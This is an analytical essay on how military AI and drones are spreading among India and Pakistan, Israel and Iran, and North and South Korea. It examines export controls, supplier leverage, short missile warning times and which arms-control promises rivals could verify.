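Defenders of compute limits can reply that the limits are meant to let a government act on chips before there is a model to test, not to measure how dangerous a model is. Tests also need the developer's cooperation, and an army is unlikely to hand its targeting software to a rival's inspectors. The definition Gupta and Reddie propose has a similar problem with small models. It would exclude a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining to find military targets, but retraining such a small model may take only a few ordinary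 machines and the right pictures.

The amount of compute also matters after a rival's models have caught up in quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep an advantage because it owned far more chips, and more advanced ones. If two states had equally good hacking models, one that could run 100,000 agents would be stronger than one that could run 4,000.

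Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek's R1, on chips that complied with American rules. This shows that the limits were too loose at the time, but not that limits can't work. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fall just inside the 2022 rules, and the United States banned their sale to China in 2023.

Chip controls do little to hold back drones and target recognition, where data matter more than compute and one cheap module is enough. The case for them is stronger for hacking and other work that depends on frontier models, because they can limit how soon a rival gets the next model and how many copies it can run. Officials who want to keep AI out of weapons would do better to watch for labelled military images and for companies that adapt models to particular weapons, since counting data-centre chips will reveal neither.

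## What the spread means for regional rivals

Most regional rivals can run the AI they want on fewer chips than export limits would block. Their military gains depend more on who will sell them drones, satellites and software, and on what their own engineers can build, than on those limits. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and buy from competing suppliers. Israel has an unacknowledged nuclear arsenal and has been fighting Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, for much of 2026. North Korea has nuclear weapons, while South Korea relies on American protection.

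### India and Pakistan

India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. According to Vayu Aerospace's *The Loitering Munitions of South Asia* (2026), the two countries exchanged drones and missiles over the next 88 hours on a scale the region had not seen since both became nuclear powers.

The Indian Army says that AI helped it decide where to fire. In ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni describes a model trained on 26 years of data about Pakistan's forces. It predicted where a gun or missile unit would be, reportedly with 94 per cent accuracy. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) quotes the general as claiming "over 90 per cent" for tracking Pakistani sensors. Neither account describes the test, so these figures are only unverified official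 claims for now. Even if 94 of every 100 predicted positions were correct, the model may have missed hundreds of others.

India's weapons come from many suppliers. Pervaiz, in *China's Role in the May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, lists Russian air defences, French fighters, Israeli drones and American shells, which are hard to connect to one another. The Israeli drones include loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target and then dive into it. India now wants to build more of its own weapons. Its air force has ordered loitering munitions worth about $31 million from a Delhi company (Majumdar, *Indian Air Force procures longer-range Sureshastra Mk1 loitering munition*). The army wants Indian companies to develop a drone with a range of 1,000 kilometres and AI-enabled targeting that works without satellite navigation (The Week, *Indian Army on the hunt for its next big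 AI-powered weapon*, 2026).

Pakistan buys most of its equipment from China. It claimed that its Chinese J-10C fighters shot down six Indian aircraft, and Pervaiz writes that even cautious estimates include at least two French-built Rafales. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes this success to a single Chinese-origin network linking fighters and air defences. Such a network needs fast data links and trained crews but not necessarily AI, and Pervaiz credits the integration of the systems. Pakistan's Chinese HQ-9 air defences did less well, according to India's Press Information Bureau, which says the Indian Air Force jammed them and finished its mission in 23 minutes. This, too, is a combatant's claim.

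Turkey is Pakistan's other important supplier. Janes, a defence publisher, lists Turkish TB2 and Akinci drones in Pakistani service alongside the Chinese Wing Loong II and the home-built Shahpar-II. Narang (2025), writing for an Indian military think tank, says Pakistan sent 300 to 500 drones a day, including Turkish Songar and Yiha III models, and that Indian defences prevented significant damage. Pakistan's air force set up an AI centre in 2020 and its army did so in 2022, but Mirza and Mujahid (2025) put the cost of a national robotics centre with 11 laboratories at just $1.67 million.

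The evidence on cyber operations is weakest. The head of Pakistan's air force said cyberattacks helped to degrade India's military network, according to Arab News' *Pakistan, Türkiye discuss defense technology cooperation focused on drones, aerospace systems*. During the fighting, Pakistani media claimed hackers had disabled 70 per cent of India's power grid, but the Indian government denied it. Neither claim shows that AI played a part.

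### Israel and Iran

Israel develops much of its military AI at home, including Gospel and Lavender, the targeting tools it used in Gaza. It relies on American companies for much of its cloud computing and on the United States for aircraft and bombs.

Iran builds its own drones, partly from foreign civilian components. The basic Shahed-136 flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so it needs no AI. Iranian officials have claimed since 2023 that their Abu Mahdi naval cruise missile uses AI, but have offered no test results. Ukraine may provide better evidence of AI in Iranian weapons. IISS, a research institute in London, mentions a weapon on the Russian side with electro-optical sensors, reportedly delivered from Iran (IISS, 2026). These sensors could send images to a target-recognition model or just to a pilot.

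The war that began in February 2026 tested the large lead in targeting that the United States and Israel held over Iran. Their strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and O'Connor reports that his son now leads the country. In late November Iran's UN ambassador accused the United States of using AI to plan and carry out some 2,000 attacks in four days, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran War Updates* (2026). Iran has an interest in presenting the campaign as reckless, but the number is plausible, since the United States says it struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

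That lead did not end the war. On 25 November Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen claimed an attack on Riyadh's financial district. Israel's defence minister said that Iran was developing chemical weapons. If that is true, Iran may be looking for another way to deter an enemy whose targeting it cannot match. The Washington Institute's *Technology, War, and the Limits of Innovation Power in the Middle East* concludes that both countries have used drones and other technology successfully in battle, but that the wider strategic value remains uncertain.

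Israel and Iran both have capable hackers. A group that many analysts link to Israel has repeatedly shut down Iranian petrol stations, apparently without AI. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian state-backed hackers used its Gemini model more than any other country's did, mainly for research, translation and writing. This saved them labour, but Google found no new kind of attack.

### North and South Korea

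South Korea has a practical reason to automate. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 people in 2025, partly because of its low birth rate. It builds most of its systems at home, and has experimented for two decades with sentry guns that detect and track intruders near the border. By November 2025 it had also put five spy satellites into orbit on American rockets. The satellites support Kill Chain, a plan to destroy North Korean missiles before launch. AI could search the satellite images for mobile launchers, but Seoul has not published results showing how well this works.

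North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. The photographs showed drones hitting targets, but not whether software or a pilot had guided them. Some North Korean drones look like Israeli and Russian models, which suggests that engineers copied the airframes but doesn't show whether they copied the software. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia is helping North Korea make Shahed-type drones. North Korean troops also saw drone warfare while fighting for Russia.

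The evidence that AI helps North Korea is stronger in cyberspace. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at Western companies, sending their pay home in breach of sanctions. Some could not write basic code or professional English without it. AI therefore supplied skills that the regime would otherwise have spent years teaching, which counts against the view that a poor state must always train its own experts first.

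### Where controls caused delay

Governments and companies refused all three pairs something, with very different effects.

| What the buyer wanted | What stood in the way | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan: armed drones from the United States | American refusals | Pakistan carried out its first strike with its own Burraq, which resembles a Chinese drone, in 2015, several years after it first asked |
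| Iran: modern combat aircraft | Decades of American sanctions, and UN arms restrictions for part of that time | Iran kept flying aircraft from the 1970s and put its money into missiles and drones |
| South Korea: Global Hawk surveillance drones | American caution under a missile-control agreement, then disputes over price | South Korea asked in the mid-2000s and received the first one in 2019 |
| Israel: Microsoft cloud and AI services for an intelligence unit | Microsoft cut off some services in 2025 over mass surveillance of Palestinians | The unit had reportedly begun moving its data elsewhere within days of the first press reports |
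| North Korea and Iran: American hosted models | Sanctions and the developers' own rules | Operators used false identities and foreign accounts |

The refusals delayed large aircraft by years but barely delayed software. None stopped a state from finding a substitute, and Iran's substitute was more useful in this war than a few dozen newer fighters might have been.

### A lead that may not last

South Korea and Israel can usually buy access to a frontier model when it comes out. North Korea and Iran have to use disguised accounts or wait for a comparable open-weight model. For hacking ability, that wait has recently been about four to seven months.

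A lead helps only if it lasts longer than the time needed to exploit it. If a hacking unit needs three months to get into a rival's military network, a five-month lead leaves it two months to use its advantage. An army that needs two years to buy drones and train crews gets nothing from the same lead. A lead based on satellites lasts far longer, because a country such as North Korea cannot copy them the way it can copy software.

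A crisis can become more dangerous when one side's military lead is about to end. The stronger side may want to act while it can, and the weaker side may expect this and strike first. Fujimoto and Benz recall that when the Soviet Union began to narrow America's nuclear lead, American planners started to consider the value of using nuclear weapons first. The United States never did, and regional leaders may be equally cautious. But regional rivals cannot inspect each other's software, so a claim of 94 per cent accuracy can cause alarm even if it is false.

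### What suppliers can take back

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the United States or China can withdraw access to it within days. Their main example is the American order of June 2026, which cut off allies as well as rivals. They draw on the work of political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who explain that a state at the centre of a network can gain power by cutting others off or by monitoring what passes through it. If South Korean planners used a hosted American model, they would have to worry about losing access and about being monitored.

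Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, which most states could not afford to do. Pakistan instead became the first foreign country to receive the military-grade signal from China's BeiDou, in 2018, according to Ahmad (2025). This shifted some of its dependence from the United States to China.

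A supplier's leverage depends on what it provides. It can cut off a satellite signal or a hosted model at once. If it withholds missiles and spare parts, the buyer runs short over weeks or months. The buyer can keep using drones it already has and model weights it has downloaded, so the supplier can deny only the next version. Suppliers can also lose access to parts they buy from others. Canada stopped selling Turkey the cameras for its TB2 drones after Azerbaijan used TB2s against Armenia in 2020, and Turkey switched to a camera of its own.

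China gains influence even from models it gives away. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy of releasing model weights for free, selling the other technology needed to use them, and profiting from the dependence that follows. An army can avoid much of this dependence by running the weights on hardware from elsewhere. However, Woodward and Rogoyski warn that states treating Chinese models as insurance against the United States would be exposed if Beijing stopped publishing new ones.

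In *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI*, Cai and Zhang (2025) think that smaller states can gain leverage. They write that Pakistan adapts technology it receives from others, India hedges among several suppliers, and South Korea controls a bottleneck. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, so American companies depend on them too. Cai and Zhang expect this mutual dependence to restrain states, but they also expect AI to leave less time for decisions.

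The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 gives little support to the idea that China would restrain Pakistan. The Star's *China leveraged India-Pakistan conflict to test military edge* (2025) reports that, according to a US congressional commission, China used the conflict "to test and advertise" its weapons. The commission also said that China gave Pakistan real-time intelligence and later offered it a large new arms package. Outlook India's *US Report Says China Used India-Pakistan Clash To Test Its New Weapons* notes that both countries deny Chinese involvement. If the commission is right, China could have held Pakistan back but gained more from watching its weapons in use.

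India wants to escape foreign suppliers' leverage by making more of its own software. In *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code*, Ranjan, an Indian official, cites some 650 defence contracts with start-ups. Foreign suppliers can't block an army from using home-built code, but the code may be worse than what the army could have bought, and it still runs on imported chips.

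### Short warning and small arsenals

Regional rivals have much less time than the United States and Russia to check a warning. A ballistic missile on the path that needs the least energy takes roughly:

time ≈ √(2 × distance ÷ *g*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula leaves out the Earth's curvature and the minute or so in which the engine burns, so the real times are somewhat longer.

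| Route | Distance | Approximate flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Pyongyang to Seoul | 195 km | 3.3 minutes |
| Islamabad to Delhi | 690 km | 6.3 minutes |
| Tehran to Tel Aviv | 1,590 km | 9.5 minutes |

If sensors take one minute to detect a missile launched at Seoul and officers take two to confirm it, leaders have about 20 seconds left to decide how to respond. AI could speed up detection and confirmation, but it would also tempt governments to let software make the decision.

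Small arsenals add to the pressure, because an attacker who gets modestly better at finding weapons can remove most of a small force's chance of surviving. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) estimates that Pakistan has about 170 warheads, and North Korea probably has far fewer. A 2022 North Korean law requires an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. South Korea's Kill Chain, which aims to prevent a nuclear attack, could therefore trigger one if it threatened that system.

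An incident near the Pakistani city of Sargodha shows how a cheap weapon could cause such a crisis by accident. During the fighting of May 2025, something appeared to hit the nearby Kirana Hills, where reports place an underground nuclear store. The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026) reports an explanation given in August 2026 by General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff. He said India had sent loitering munitions to hunt for radars around Sargodha. They could fly for about two hours, and one that found no radar may have come down on the hills, about 10 kilometres to the north. NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* says the munition was probably an Israeli-designed Harop.

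Pakistan rejects the account and says no strategic site was damaged. Chauhan was suggesting a likely cause, not reporting an investigation. If the explanation is correct, the weapon ran out of time rather than mistaking a bunker for a radar, so a test of its target recognition would not have revealed the problem. The Indian Army wants its new long-range drone to fly at least 400 kilometres an hour, a speed at which 10 kilometres takes 90 seconds. Pakistani commanders would have had little time to work out whether India was attacking an airbase or their nuclear weapons.

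Leaders do not always assume the worst. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan did not retaliate. But the two countries were at peace then, and there was only one missile.

### Whether cheap AI steadies the balance

Cheap AI could also make war less attractive by helping the weaker side defend itself. A small country that cannot match its neighbour's air force can still buy thousands of drones that find vehicles and keep flying through jamming. It can use open-weight models to repair its networks, and software to place decoys where an attacker will waste missiles on them. A country that expects a long war with heavy losses has more reason not to attack.

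Recent wars provide some support for this. Cai and Zhang cite the Houthis, who used cheap drones against ships in the Red Sea. A defender who fires a $2 million missile at a $2,000 drone spends a thousand times as much as the attacker. Afghanistan has few working combat aircraft, but Janes reports that it now attacks Pakistan with commercial drones and home-built loitering munitions. Iran has also kept fighting despite the loss of its leader and strikes on thousands of targets.

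In all three cases, however, the weaker side used its drones to attack. The drones helped it resist or punish a stronger opponent, but they did not bring peace. Much of the equipment did not use AI, so the advantage came from low cost and large numbers. In May 2025, drones may have made it easier for India and Pakistan to begin attacking, since neither had to risk a pilot. They may then have made it easier to stop, because a lost drone creates less public pressure for revenge than a dead or captured pilot.

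Drones also make small provocations easier. In 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged former president Yoon Suk Yeol with ordering drone flights over Pyongyang to provoke the North and justify martial law. Yoon denies the charge. Sending a crewed aircraft would require more people to agree and would risk losing the crew.

The argument that AI is stabilising is therefore strongest for tools that are hard to use in an attack, such as software that repairs networks, spots incoming drones or manages decoys, and weakest for long-range drones, whose deployment a neighbour cannot distinguish from preparations for a first strike.

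### What rivals could promise each other

Even if denial only delays the spread of military AI, rivals might still agree on how to use what they have. Among national leaders, those of the United States and China came closest to such an agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections or cover the warning systems and target lists that people use to make that decision.

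In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command that called for human control. More than 110 states voted in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, have lost support among the leading powers. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at The Hague in 2023. Israel attended but did not sign. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed plan that included human control over nuclear decisions, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. North Korea has not taken part in the process.

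Talks on autonomous weapons have lasted longer. Mishra and colleagues trace them to 2013, when members of a UN convention on conventional weapons began to discuss systems that choose and attack targets without human supervision. A group of government experts agreed on general principles in 2019, including the importance of human supervision. The group considered options ranging from a binding treaty to a statement that existing law is enough. Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013, while India has resisted a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Neither Iran nor North Korea belongs to it.

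No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. The experts met again in 2026, and at the end of October Singh (2026), in *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, reported that governments would decide the next steps in November. Even a decision to negotiate would not by itself restrict any weapon, because a treaty binds only states that ratify it.

A promise of human control is as hard to verify as a ban on drones that choose their own targets, because the owner can change the software once inspectors have left. Watching the weapon in use does not help much, because an air-defence battery that waits for an officer's approval and one that fires by itself may both launch within seconds. The owner also has a good reason to refuse inspection, because a rival with a copy of the software could practise fooling it.

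Governments can more easily check promises about where weapons go and what they hit.

| Promise | What a rival could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Keep drones out of a strip along the border | Radar tracks and wreckage | The software on board |
| Keep weapons away from listed nuclear sites | Radar tracks, wreckage and damage | Whether a violation was deliberate |
| Announce tests of long-range drones | Whether a launch came with a warning | The purpose of the test |
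| Stay out of nuclear command networks | Intrusions that the defender discovers | Undiscovered intrusions, and often who was responsible |
| Keep people in control of nuclear launches | Published doctrine and perhaps a demonstration | What the software would do in a crisis |

India and Pakistan already have agreements they could extend. A 1988 agreement bars them from attacking each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. A 2005 agreement requires notice of ballistic missile tests but does not cover cruise missiles or drones. They could add long-range drones to the 2005 agreement, and program loitering munitions to crash in uninhabited areas if they find no target. Neither country could verify the other's programming, but each could see where the other's drones came down.

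The two Koreas tried such limits in a 2018 agreement that banned drones within 10 kilometres of the land border in the west and 15 kilometres in the east. Radar operators could check compliance without knowing anything about the drones' software. North Korea broke the ban in December 2022 by sending five drones across the border, one of which reached the edge of the no-fly zone around the president's office in Seoul. South Korea suspended the flight restrictions in November 2023, after the North launched a spy satellite, and North Korea then abandoned the whole agreement.
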